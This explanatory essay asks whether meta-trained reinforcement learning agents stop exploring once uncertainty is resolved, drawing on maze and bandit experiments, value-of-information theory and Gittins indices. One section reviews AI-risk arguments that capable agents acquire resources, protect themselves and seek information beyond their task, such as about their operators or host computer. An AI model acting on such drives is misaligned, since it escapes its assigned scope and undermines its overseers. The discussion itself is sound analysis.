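# Self-limiting exploration: whether learned information-seeking stops when uncertainty is resolved

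## The question and the ideas it needs

Self-limiting exploration is the tendency of a learning agent to gather information about an unfamiliar task until it knows enough to do the task well, and then to stop gathering it. For example, researchers put a software agent into a maze it has never seen, with a hidden goal. The agent wanders, backs out of dead ends and eventually reaches the goal. When the researchers return it to the start of the same maze, it goes more or less straight to the goal.

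Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, trained an agent to find a goal in a maze. It saw only small first-person images and could step forward, turn slightly left or turn slightly right. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 points for each step. In small test mazes that it had not seen in training, it took an average of 50.3 steps on its first attempt and 34.8 on its second. In larger mazes, the averages were 140.5 and 105.9. An agent that moved at random took about 188 steps on both attempts in the small mazes, so the second attempt was no easier in itself, and the trained agent had learned something during the first.

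The straight walk is typical, but there are exceptions. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) ran a similar experiment in *RL²* and found that the second route was no longer than the first in 91.7% of small mazes but in only 71.4% of large ones. Their agent sometimes forgot where the goal was and kept searching. In *METTA* (2026), two of the agents compared kept retracing old paths through a maze even after reaching the goal, in one case probably because of poor memory between attempts. An agent that searches again because it has forgotten the answer differs from one that knows the answer and searches anyway, though the two can look alike from outside.

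Mishra and colleagues' agent stopped searching once it had found the goal, although nobody had programmed it to. The question is why it stopped, and whether we should expect similar behavior from much more capable agents. Some writers on AI risk expect such agents to want information whatever their goal is. Answering the question takes a few ideas from machine learning.

### Learning within a task and across tasks

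Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action based on what it has observed so far, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses the example of a racing game in which the actions are steering, speed and braking, and the reward is 1 for finishing the track and 0 otherwise. With that reward alone, a slow finish scores the same as a fast one. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, which multiplies a reward arriving *t* steps from now by γ^*t*. The penalty per step in the mazes has much the same effect.

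An episode is one run at a task, which ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of time. The agent's lifetime is the period over which its reward counts, and it can include several episodes of the same task. Duan and colleagues call this period a trial, and other authors call it an episode. Mishra and colleagues gave their agents a lifetime of two episodes in each maze. If the lifetime had ended when the agent first reached the goal, remembering the route would have earned it no further reward.

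An agent trained in one maze learns the way through that maze and is of little use in another. Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains one agent on a task distribution instead: a collection of tasks together with the probability of drawing each. Duan and colleagues trained on 1,000 random combinations of layout and goal position and tested on 1,000 new ones. No single route works across them. What carries over is a way of finding goals in mazes of that kind. In symbols, training looks for the network settings θ that achieve

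$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

where *M* is a task drawn from the distribution ρ, *r_t* is the reward at step *t*, and *H* is the last step of the lifetime. Because the sum runs over the whole lifetime, steps spent searching count against the agent and steps saved later count in its favour.

The agent is a neural network with a memory. Early work used a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its last action and the reward that followed. The experimenters keep the hidden state across episodes of the same task and reset it when a new task begins.

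Learning then happens at two speeds. In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm makes small changes over thousands of tasks to the network's weights, the connection strengths that govern how it responds to its inputs. In the inner loop, within a single task, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes. The experimenters freeze the weights before testing, so the agent can store what it learns about a new maze only in its hidden state.

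There is decent evidence that this depends on the network's memory. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes a maze whose goal moves to a new place for each task. A network with memory took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on each later visit. A network without memory showed no improvement between visits. In the paper's simpler choice tasks, removing the reward signal from the network's inputs reduced its performance to chance. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes the same shortening of routes in random 10-by-10 mazes when the agent returns to the start but keeps its hidden state. Networks without a comparable gated memory rarely showed it.

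### Belief

It helps to describe what the agent has found out as a belief: the probabilities it gives to the possible tasks. The belief before any observation is the prior, and the belief afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(\text{task}\mid\text{observations}) \;\propto\; P(\text{observations}\mid\text{task})\times P(\text{task})$$

Wang and colleagues describe a maze with four alcoves, one of which holds the goal. Suppose each alcove is equally likely to hold it, with probability 1/4. An agent that finds one empty should raise the probability of each of the others to 1/3. After a second empty alcove, the remaining two should each have probability 1/2, and after a third, the agent knows the goal is in the last one without looking.

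Most uncertainty fades more gradually than that. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biologist estimating the average length of a newly discovered insect species. Before measuring any specimens, she expects an average of about 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. She then measures specimens of 16, 12 and 15 cm. On these numbers, her uncertainty about the average falls from 3 cm to 1.66 cm after the first specimen, 1.28 cm after the second and 1.08 cm after the third, when her best estimate is 13.8 cm. Each further specimen reduces her uncertainty by less, while the effort of catching one presumably stays the same.

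A trained network does not write out probabilities like these, and it may not need to. When an agent chooses repeatedly between options that pay either 1 or 0, with unrelated odds, a count of each option's successes and failures contains all the relevant information from past choices. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks on small problems of this sort with the Bayes-optimal agent, which earns the highest expected total reward for a given prior, and found their behaviour nearly indistinguishable.

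### Exploration, exploitation and regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payouts. The name refers to a row of slot machines, and the options are called arms. Bandit problems present the conflict between exploration and exploitation in its simplest form. An agent explores when it chooses actions in order to learn about the task, and exploits when it chooses whatever looks best given what it already knows. A probe is an action taken for what it reveals, and it usually has a downside, if only the loss of the reward the agent could have had from another action.

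Wang and colleagues built a bandit problem in which the most informative action gives up immediate reward. Nine of its ten ordinary arms return 1 and the other returns 5, and the position of the good arm changes from task to task. An eleventh arm returns between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the good arm, so 0.2 means arm 2. The agent gets five pulls. On the first pull, an ordinary arm returns 1.4 on average and the eleventh only 0.55, so an agent maximizing only its next reward would never pull the eleventh. But pulling it once and then the good arm four times returns 20.55 on average, while trying the ordinary arms one by one until the good one turns up, then staying with it, returns 11.

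The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and the good arm from then on. A second pull of the eleventh would have given up at least 4 in reward and revealed nothing new. More generally, a probe is worth making only while the expected gain from acting on its result exceeds what is lost by making it. Not every algorithm stops at the right moment. UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that favours arms it has seldom tried, sampled every arm once in this task even when it had found the good one early.

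Researchers score such behaviour by regret, the reward an agent gives up by not choosing the best arm every time:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^{*}-\mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Here μ* is the average payout of the best arm, and μ with the subscript *a_t* is the average payout of the arm the agent chose at step *t*. Maximising total reward is equivalent to minimising regret. In the eleven-arm bandit, the trained agent's regret averages 4.45 after the first pull and does not grow afterwards.

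An agent that settles on one of the arms paying 1 has also stopped exploring, and its regret grows by 4 with every pull. The end of exploration is therefore weak evidence that the agent knew enough. Trained agents also stop too early. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent trained with RL² usually found one goal square, then exploited it without exploring further. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes a maze in which the agent can see where the objects are but not whether each is a treasure or a trap. Visiting an object for the first time loses reward on average, and the agent gains reward by returning to the treasures. Two of the three standard methods tested, including RL², produced agents that only turned in circles on the spot, so they resolved none of their uncertainty about the objects.

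### The claim about capable agents

The case for expecting advanced AI to seek information comes from a broader argument about goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. According to the transcript of Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), such systems will model and improve themselves (including the rate at which they learn), guard their goals, protect themselves and acquire space, time, energy and matter. The talk does not list acquiring information as a separate drive. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the underlying idea more carefully as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the things that raise the chance of success for a wide range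 of final goals in a wide range of situations. His examples include improvements to the agent's own cognition. Information also fits the definition, since a chess player and a paperclip manufacturer both choose better when they know more about their circumstances. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people can do things like file tax returns for purely instrumental reasons.

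An agent might also come to seek information without reasoning about its goals. If finding out which task it faces increases reward across thousands of training tasks, the outer loop will strengthen whatever dispositions lead to finding out, and the agent could carry these into new situations as habits. This is a hypothesis, and the nearest evidence for it is indirect. Wang and colleagues used a model-free training algorithm, which adjusts choices based on past reward and does not plan with a model of the environment, yet it produced an agent that gave up immediate reward for information. In another of their experiments, the trained agent's choices matched the pattern that neuroscientists conventionally interpret as planning, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was doing something simpler. An agent that works out what information is worth can notice when it is worth nothing,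 but an agent acting from habit stops when it learned to stop in training, so on other tasks it could stop too soon or carry on too long.

Discussions of exploration often combine four claims that need separate evidence. The weakest is that agents seek information at all. The maze agent does, in the sense that its early steps serve to reveal where the goal is, even though it later stops exploring.

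A much stronger claim is that agents seek information without limit. An agent that stops exploring once its uncertainty is resolved looks like direct counterevidence. How much this counts depends on how closely the agent's situation resembles a maze, where seeing the goal once resolves the uncertainty. An agent that could never be completely certain it had succeeded would always have something left to check.

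One can also claim that agents value information for its own sake, not only as a means to reward. After its first success, the maze agent went to the goal without exploring the corridors it had never visited. We would expect this if it valued information only as a means. But each step reduced its reward, so a mild preference for novelty could have been present and outweighed. Telling these explanations apart requires a case in which gathering useless information reduces reward little or not at all.

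The last claim is that agents seek information beyond their assigned task, for instance about the people running them or the computer they run on. The maze agent could only step forward and turn, so it could learn nothing but the layout of the maze. The fact that it stopped exploring is almost no evidence about what an agent would do with a web browser and a file system.

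## Why an ideal learner stops probing

The trained agent in the eleven-arm bandit paid for information once and never again. To see why that was right, we need a way to say what a probe is worth. Start with the best payoff the agent can expect if it acts on what it already believes. Then work out the payoff it can expect if it sees the result of the probe before choosing. The value of information is the difference:

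$$\text{VoI}=\underbrace{\sum_{o}P(o)\,\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,o]}_{\text{choose after seeing the result}}\;-\;\underbrace{\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]}_{\text{choose now}}$$

Here *o* is a possible result of the probe, *a* is an action and *U* is the payoff.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts an example that the Polish logician Hosiasson gave in 1931. A photographer has to decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which he can do only in fine weather. Suppose the chance of fine weather is 60%, and the trip earns him 10 if it is fine and costs him 4 if it rains. His expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 if he goes and 0 if he stays at home. With a perfect forecast he would go only in fine weather, and his expected gain would be 0.6 × 10 = 6. The forecast is therefore worth 6 − 4.4 = 1.6 to him.

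The blog post *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* traces this measure to Ronald Howard, a pioneer of operations research, who asked in 1966 how much a decision maker would pay a clairvoyant to remove an uncertainty. He observed that two equally random processes can have very different economic consequences, so the amount of uncertainty does not determine the price. Suppose the photographer also had indoor work in the town, worth 5 to him on a rainy day. That would more than cover the 4 he loses on the trip, so he would go whatever the forecast. The forecast would then be worth nothing to him, though he would be just as unsure about the weather as before.

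### Free evidence and costly evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative value. Suppose an agent must choose among several acts, and the payoff *u_ij* of act *j* depends on which hypothesis *H_i* is true. Before choosing, it can run a free experiment with possible outcomes *E_k*. As Torsell sets out the proof, it comes down to one inequality:

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}\;\geq\;\max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

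The agent picks the best act for each outcome on the left side, and a single act for all outcomes on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that can choose a different act for each outcome can also choose the same one every time. The two sides are equal only when one act is best whatever the outcome.

The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, that it will then choose whichever act looks best, and that running the experiment doesn't affect how the acts turn out. Ramsey had already proved a version of the result, that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note left unpublished at his death in 1930. Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

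Good's theorem shows that a rational agent has no reason to refuse free evidence. But if the evidence can't change the agent's choice, its value is exactly zero, and the agent has no reason to collect it either. The theorem therefore allows an agent to keep collecting useless free evidence for ever or to stop immediately. A rational agent is guaranteed to stop only if collecting evidence reduces its utility.

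Probing nearly always has a cost, if only the reward the agent could have earned in that time. Wheeler, a philosopher, argues that the supposed exceptions to Good's principle all involve a hidden cost of learning. Once we count that cost, the agent has an ordinary trade-off between improving its choice and what it gives up to do so. Satiation is the point at which no further probe is worth its cost, and we can calculate that point exactly for simple problems.

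### One perfect probe

Suppose an agent faces either task A or task B and has *N* turns left. On each turn it can take the action that suits A, take the action that suits B, or probe. The action that suits the actual task earns 1 and the other earns 0, but the agent receives its total only at the end, so it learns nothing from these actions. A probe earns nothing but reveals the task.

Let *q* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong. If it acts on its guess for all *N* turns, it can expect *N*(1 − *q*). If it probes first, it loses one turn and is right on all the others, for a total of *N* − 1. Probing is better when

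$$N-1 > N(1-q), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{1}{N}.$$

An agent that is 95% sure the task is A has *q* = 0.05. With 10 turns left, acting on that guess earns 9.5 on average and probing earns 9, so the agent should stop probing even though it is still unsure. With 100 turns left, acting on the guess earns 95 on average and probing earns 99, so with the same belief it should probe. The two choices earn the same with 20 turns left.

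If the probe is worth making, the agent should make it immediately. An agent that guesses for *k* turns and then probes can expect *N* − 1 − *kq*, so each turn of delay lowers this amount by *q*. An ideal learner therefore explores early, when it has the most time left to use what it finds.

The probe reduces *q* to 0, so a second one is never worthwhile, however large *N* is. But if the agent starts with any doubt, a long enough lifetime makes a probe worthwhile. A one-in-a-million chance of being wrong justifies a probe when more than a million turns remain. So whether an agent with some doubt is sure enough to stop depends on how many turns it has left.

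### Noisy probes

Real evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose each probe gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, with independent errors, and the agent initially considers A and B equally likely. A result in favour of A is four times as likely if the task is A than if it is B, so it multiplies the odds on A by 4, and a result in favour of B divides them by 4. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of results for one answer minus the number for the other. A lead of 3 gives odds of 64 to 1.

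In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for such situations. An agent using it samples until the odds pass an upper or a lower threshold, then decides. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) recounts Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's proof that, among tests with no larger error rates, this one needs the fewest samples on average, whichever answer is true. An agent willing to be wrong with probability α in either direction should stop when the log odds reach about log((1 − α)/α), according to the approximation in *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection*.

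In *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, Heesen (2013) used the test to find how much evidence a scientist should gather about a yes-or-no question when each observation carries a penalty *c* and a wrong conclusion carries a penalty *β*. He derived the best lead to wait for from *β*/*c* and the rate of misleading results. In our example, a probe loses about one turn's reward and a wrong conclusion loses about *N* turns' reward, so *β*/*c* is roughly *N*. With 20% noise, Heesen's formulas give the following.

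| Turns remaining (*N*) | Lead at which to stop | Average number of probes | Chance of being wrong on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 100 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 8.3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 11.7 | 0.006% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 16.7 | 0.0001% |

The number of probes grows roughly with the logarithm of *N*. The agent probes until its chance of being wrong falls to about 1/*N*, which requires odds roughly proportional to *N*. Each extra point of lead multiplies the odds by 4, and the lead grows by 0.6 per probe on average. An agent with a million turns has 100,000 times as many turns as one with 10, but makes only about 17 times as many probes. It spends well under a hundredth of a percent of its turns exploring, compared with a tenth for the 10-turn agent.

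The total amount of exploration grows without limit as the agent's lifetime gets longer, but its share of the agent's actions shrinks toward zero. I suspect people sometimes confuse these two facts when they ask whether exploration is "bounded".

Heesen also found that most questions warrant little evidence. If a wrong conclusion is no worse than making thirteen observations, it is never best to make more than one. If it is as bad as making a hundred, it is never best to wait for a lead above 4, however noisy the observations are. When observations are barely more informative than a coin toss, it is best to make none. The agent's starting belief doesn't change how convinced it must be to stop, so an agent that begins nearly convinced stops sooner.

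The value-of-information formula can undervalue a probe when it considers only that probe. Suppose the lead is 1, so the agent is 80% confident in A, and it considers exactly one more probe. A result for A raises its confidence to 94%, and it still chooses A. A result for B lowers its confidence to 50%, where A is as good a choice as B. Neither result makes switching an improvement, so the formula gives the probe a value of zero. Yet with 100 turns left, the agent should keep probing until the lead is 3, because the probe is valuable as the start of a series. An ideal learner therefore has to count the later probes that each result might lead to.

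### Planning through one's own learning

The standard way to do this is to treat what the agent has learned as part of its situation. A Markov decision process is a task described by its states, the actions available, the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the agent doesn't know which task it faces, and the state has two parts: its physical state *s*, such as its position in a maze, and the history *h* of everything it has observed. The value of being in such a state satisfies

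$$V(s,h)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma\,V(s',h')\;\big|\;s,h,a\,\big]$$

where *r* is the next reward, *s′* and *h′* are the physical state and history that follow, and the agent takes the expectation using its posterior given *h*. An action that reveals something useful leads to a more valuable *h′*, so the agent may choose it even if the immediate reward is poor. The equation has no separate term for curiosity. The agent explores only because it expects to earn more of the ordinary reward later, unlike an agent whose designers pay it an exploration bonus.

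Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, illustrate the process with a caterpillar. It hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. There is a 10% chance that eating on a neighbouring bush gives 150 per step, and a 90% chance that it gives nothing. Moving between the plants gives a reward of −5. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

If the caterpillar stays, it learns nothing new, so it faces the same choice at the next step and stays again. Its total is 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. If it goes to the bush and tries eating, it will find out which case it is in. If there is food, it stays there for ever. If there is none, it returns to the weed and never leaves. The value of taking that first bite at the bush is

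$$0.1\times\frac{150}{0.05}+0.9\times\left(0-5\gamma+\gamma^2\,\frac{21}{0.05}\right)\approx 637,$$

and the value of setting out from the weed is −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600. That is well above 420, so the caterpillar should look, even though it will find nothing nine times out of ten. One bite resolves the uncertainty, and from then on there is nothing left to explore.

Lidayan and colleagues compare this with an algorithm that has the same beliefs but plans as though they would never change, so it considers only fixed plans. Eating at the weed forever is worth 420, moving to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth 280, and moving back and forth is worth −100. The algorithm picks the weed and never learns what is in the bush. It undervalues trying the bush because a plan with fixed beliefs can't include going back after a disappointment. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common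 reinforcement learning algorithms behave much like this, because planning over every possible history is intractable.

They use "value of information" to mean the value of the knowledge an agent already holds, which is the value of its present state given its history minus the value of the same physical state given only its initial beliefs. This can be negative. For example, a caterpillar that finds the bush empty and returns to the weed can expect 420, down from 600 before it looked, so by their formula its knowledge is worth −180. Going to look was still the right decision, and the value of information was positive in Howard and Good's sense, which applies to a probe the agent has not yet made.

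Actions often earn reward and supply information at the same time, which makes it hard to say when exploration ends. The blog post on epistemic actions (another name for probes) separates an action's reward from its information by comparing the action's value when the agent will see later observations with its value when it won't. In a grid where the agent sees its own position only through noise, any movement reduces its uncertainty, so it can head straight for the goal. In a small T-shaped maze, the agent starts between two possible goals, and a signal in the opposite direction shows which is correct. Reaching the right goal earns 1 and reaching the wrong one costs 10. Guessing would lose 4.5 on average, so the agent first makes two moves away from both goals, purely for information.

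### A price for each option

With many options, the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. In the 1970s, John Gittins developed a shortcut for some problems. The learner gives each option a single number, its index, and always takes the option with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains this method with the Pandora's box problem from economics, in which an agent can pay to open boxes that each contain an unknown reward, and at the end keeps the reward from one open box.

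Suppose one open box contains 10, and two closed boxes cost 1 each to open. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, box 1 would be better, with an expected gain of 1 against 0.6 for box 2. Since it can open both, it does better to start with box 2 and open box 1 only if box 2 is empty. This earns 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for the opposite order.

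The index of a closed box is the reward an agent would need to have in hand for opening the box to stop being worthwhile. For box 1, this is the value *G* that solves ½(14 − *G*) = 1, so *G* = 12. For box 2, it is 13. The agent should stop when its best reward in hand exceeds the index of every closed box. An agent holding 10 opens box 2, then opens box 1 if its best reward is still below 12. An agent holding 12.5 opens only box 2, and one holding 13.5 opens neither, even though it doesn't know what they contain.

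*The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) defines a slot machine's Gittins index as the smallest charge per play at which walking away immediately is as good as playing on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the index as combining an arm's expected payoff with the value of the information from pulling it. An arm that has paid out once in two pulls therefore has a higher index than an arm that has paid out 100 times in 200, although both have paid half the time. As the agent keeps pulling an arm, the information component shrinks and the index approaches the arm's average payoff. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal when the arms are unrelated, the agent's lifetime is endless and the discount factor is constant. Scully and Terenin acknowledge that the index gives exact answers only for a limited class of problems.

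### Settling on the worse option

An ideal learner can stop exploring too early, in the sense that it would have earned more had it known the truth. For example, if γ is below about 0.815, the caterpillar values future meals too little to justify the journey. At γ = 0.8, staying is worth 105 and exploring about 100.5, so the caterpillar eats weed forever, even though there is a one-in-ten chance that the next plant has food worth seven times as much.

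The economist Michael Rothschild proved a stronger result in 1974. He showed that a seller choosing among a finite set of prices, without knowing how customers will respond to each, may never learn which price is best, even by experimenting optimally. Bad luck can cause this even after the seller has tried the best price.

In a simple bandit problem, one arm is known to pay 1 half the time, and a new arm pays 1 either 60% or 40% of the time, which the agent considers equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal policy is to pull the new arm until its failures outnumber its successes by two, and then switch to the known arm. At that point the agent still gives the new arm a 31% chance of being better. But pulling the known arm gives no information about the new one, so the agent's belief stays the same and it never switches back. If the new arm is better, the chance that its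 failures ever outnumber its successes by two is (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9, so an ideal learner permanently abandons it 44% of the time.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent leaves only when the deficit reaches six, and the chance of wrongly abandoning the better arm falls to (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) explains that the discount factor sets how much weight learning the truth gets relative to earning reward, and that a fixed lifetime does the same when there is no discounting. The agent with 10 turns left and a 95% belief does not discount, and it too stops probing without finding out which task it faces.

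The discounted agent can be rational even when it settles on the worse arm, because always avoiding that mistake would give up more discounted reward than it would gain. Jacko describes another tradition in bandit theory, going back to Herbert Robbins, that ranks eventually identifying the better arm above the reward earned along the way. An agent built to that standard can never stop exploring for good, because any finite number of pulls leaves some chance of error. Whether an ideal learner stops therefore depends partly on its objective.

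### Three reasons to stop

An ideal learner may stop probing because it has resolved its uncertainty. After the perfect probe, the agent knows that the task is A and would learn nothing from further probes. Giving it more time or reducing the penalty for probing would not make it probe again. It would start exploring again only if it had reason to think the task had changed.

An ideal learner may stop probing because the answer would not change its choice. The photographer with indoor work in town doesn't check the forecast, though he has no idea whether it will rain. More time to decide wouldn't change this, but a new decision that depends on the weather might. If a friend offered him a bet on the weather, the forecast would become valuable.

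An ideal learner may also stop probing because too little time remains for the information to make up for what it loses by probing. This is why the agent with 10 turns left and a 95% belief does not probe, though it would with 90 more turns. The discounted caterpillar is in a similar position because it has unlimited time but gives little weight to most of it.

Noisy evidence never completely settles a question. The agent in the table stops at odds of about 16,000 to 1 when it has 10,000 turns left, but with a million turns left it would keep probing at the same odds. Most evidence outside toy problems is noisy, so an ideal learner that has stopped exploring will usually have stopped because further probing was no longer worthwhile, and a longer lifetime or higher stakes could make it start again.

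## How training on many tasks produces agents that stop

The photographer and the caterpillar can stop at the right moment because someone supplied the probabilities and payoffs and worked out the answer. A network in training gets no prior, no list of possible tasks and no formula for the value of a probe. Even so, the agent in the eleven-arm bandit stopped probing exactly when an ideal learner would. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the training objective, since training an agent on randomly drawn tasks means scoring it by the same quantity that defines the Bayes-optimal agent.

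### What training measures

Training, as described earlier, seeks the highest expected reward over tasks drawn from the distribution ρ. If *R* is the total reward in a lifetime, with any discounting included, then the score of a policy π is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{M}\rho(M)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid M,\pi\big]$$

The Bayes-optimal agent for the prior ρ maximises this same score, *J*(π). Designers can rarely compute the sum, but they can make a Monte Carlo estimate of it. They draw a task from ρ, let the agent play it for a lifetime, record the total reward, reset the agent's memory and draw another task. The average total reward over many tasks approaches *J*(π). Training changes the weights in whatever direction raises this average. If training raises it as far as possible, the result is a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior is the task distribution.

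Training on many tasks can teach a network to act like the best possible agent, even though nobody gives it that agent's beliefs. Suppose the noisy probe gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, and the designers draw 1,000 tasks, half of them A and half B. If the agent probes once in each, it sees a result for A in about 400 of the A tasks and 100 of the B tasks. These 500 episodes look identical to the network, so it has to respond to all of them in the same way. The action that suits A succeeds in 80% of them, which is the probability of A that Bayes' rule gives. After two results for A, about 320 A tasks and 20 B tasks remain, and the success rate rises to 94%. The network can learn from these success rates without applying Bayes' rule, because the tasks that produce each history are already in the right proportions.

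Ortega and colleagues call such data Bayes-filtered. In symbols, an agent that has seen the observations *x* up to step *t* − 1 meets the next one with probability

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{M}P(M\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid M,x_{<t})$$

which is the prediction of an ideal Bayesian who weights each possible task by its posterior probability.

Training also determines when the agent stops probing. If the probe is perfect and 950 of the 1,000 tasks are A, this recreates the agent that is 95% sure. With 10 turns, acting on A from the start earns more total reward than probing first, so training discourages probing. With 100 turns, probing first earns more, so training encourages it. Because the first probe is perfect, a second would only use up a turn, so training removes it. The training algorithm only compares total rewards, and it needs no term for uncertainty, curiosity or satiation.

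The prior in this example is just the mixture of tasks the designers chose. If they had drawn A and B equally often, guessing with 10 turns would earn 5 per task and probing first would earn 9, so the same algorithm would produce an agent that probes. A trained agent's stopping rule therefore suits the tasks and lifetime it had in training, and may not suit others.

### What the argument requires

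The argument holds only if the agent doesn't know the task at the start. If the input included a task label, the agent would learn to read the label and would never probe. The agent also needs enough memory to hold what matters about its past. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a network that predicts tosses of a coin of unknown bias. After *n* heads in *t* tosses, with every bias equally likely beforehand, the ideal prediction for heads is (*n* + 1)/(*t* + 2). The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so an ideal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails as after tails-heads. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten tosses and found that its memory states, when plotted, formed nearly the same lattice as the ideal predictor's counts.

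Training must also find the best policy, or come close, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The assumption is especially demanding for probes, because training can reinforce a probe only if the agent sometimes makes one. In Ortega and colleagues' recipe, the agent starts by choosing at random and gradually favours the actions with the highest estimated value, so it tries apparently poor actions before settling on a policy. Exploration may have stopped too early in the maze of treasures and traps described earlier, where some agents ended up turning in circles. An agent that gives up visiting unknown objects before it has learned to return to the treasures will never discover that visits can be worthwhile.

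The kind of feedback also matters. Ortega and colleagues describe agents that learn Thompson sampling, a strategy that takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, by imitating an expert who knows which task it is. In the eleven-arm bandit, an expert who knows the good arm never pulls the informative arm, so its imitator wouldn't either. The imitator would try the ordinary arms until it found the good one, and would earn little more than half as much as the ideal learner. Like the ideal learner, it would stop exploring once it found the good arm, but it would never have learned to give up reward for information.

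Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, used this kind of expert feedback to train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network received a record of a fixed policy exploring a 5-by-5 grid and learned to predict the best action from a given square. In new grids, it often went directly to the reward after seeing it once in the record. In over 60% of test runs it took shortcuts that were not in the record, compared with 2% for chance. The network made impressive use of the record, but it never chose what to look at, so going directly to the reward did not involve ending a search of its own.

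### Comparing trained agents with the computed optimum

Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on 14 problems small enough to solve exactly. In ten of them, the agent predicted the next observation from a source with unknown settings. Three of these sources had two possible outcomes, three had three, and four produced continuous values. The other four problems were two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 0 or 1 and two with rewards that varied around an unknown average. Every episode lasted 20 steps.

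The agents were recurrent networks with an LSTM layer, a kind of memory that learns what to keep and discard. The bandit agents trained for 100 million steps and the prediction agents for 10 million. For each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights. They compared the prediction agents with exact Bayesian forecasts, and the bandit agents with a player that always pulls the arm with the highest Gittins index.

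The trained predictions were almost identical to the ideal ones. On the bandits, the trained agents' regret was essentially the same as the index player's, and their choices settled on the better arm. The ten networks differed early in training, but all of them approached the ideal behaviour and stayed close to it. This supports the claim that training converges to the Bayes-optimal policy. The agents learned some parts of the 20-step episode before others.

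Agents that behave similarly could still compute differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether each agent could simulate the other. They fed both agents the same history and trained a small network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. They then checked whether the second agent, starting from the translated memory, produced the same output as the first.

The ideal agent simulated the trained one very well. The ideal agent's memory holds only a summary of each arm, such as the number of successes and failures, so the trained agent's choices seem to depend on little else. The trained agent often simulated the ideal one less accurately, probably because it had not fully learned to ignore order. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads call for the same prediction, and the ideal agent stores them identically, but the trained network may store them as different states.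 Similarity of memory alone is weak evidence here, and the matching outputs are more convincing, because untrained networks also scored well on memory similarity for the bandits. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, from which a translator can recover the counts.

### What the bandit comparison could miss

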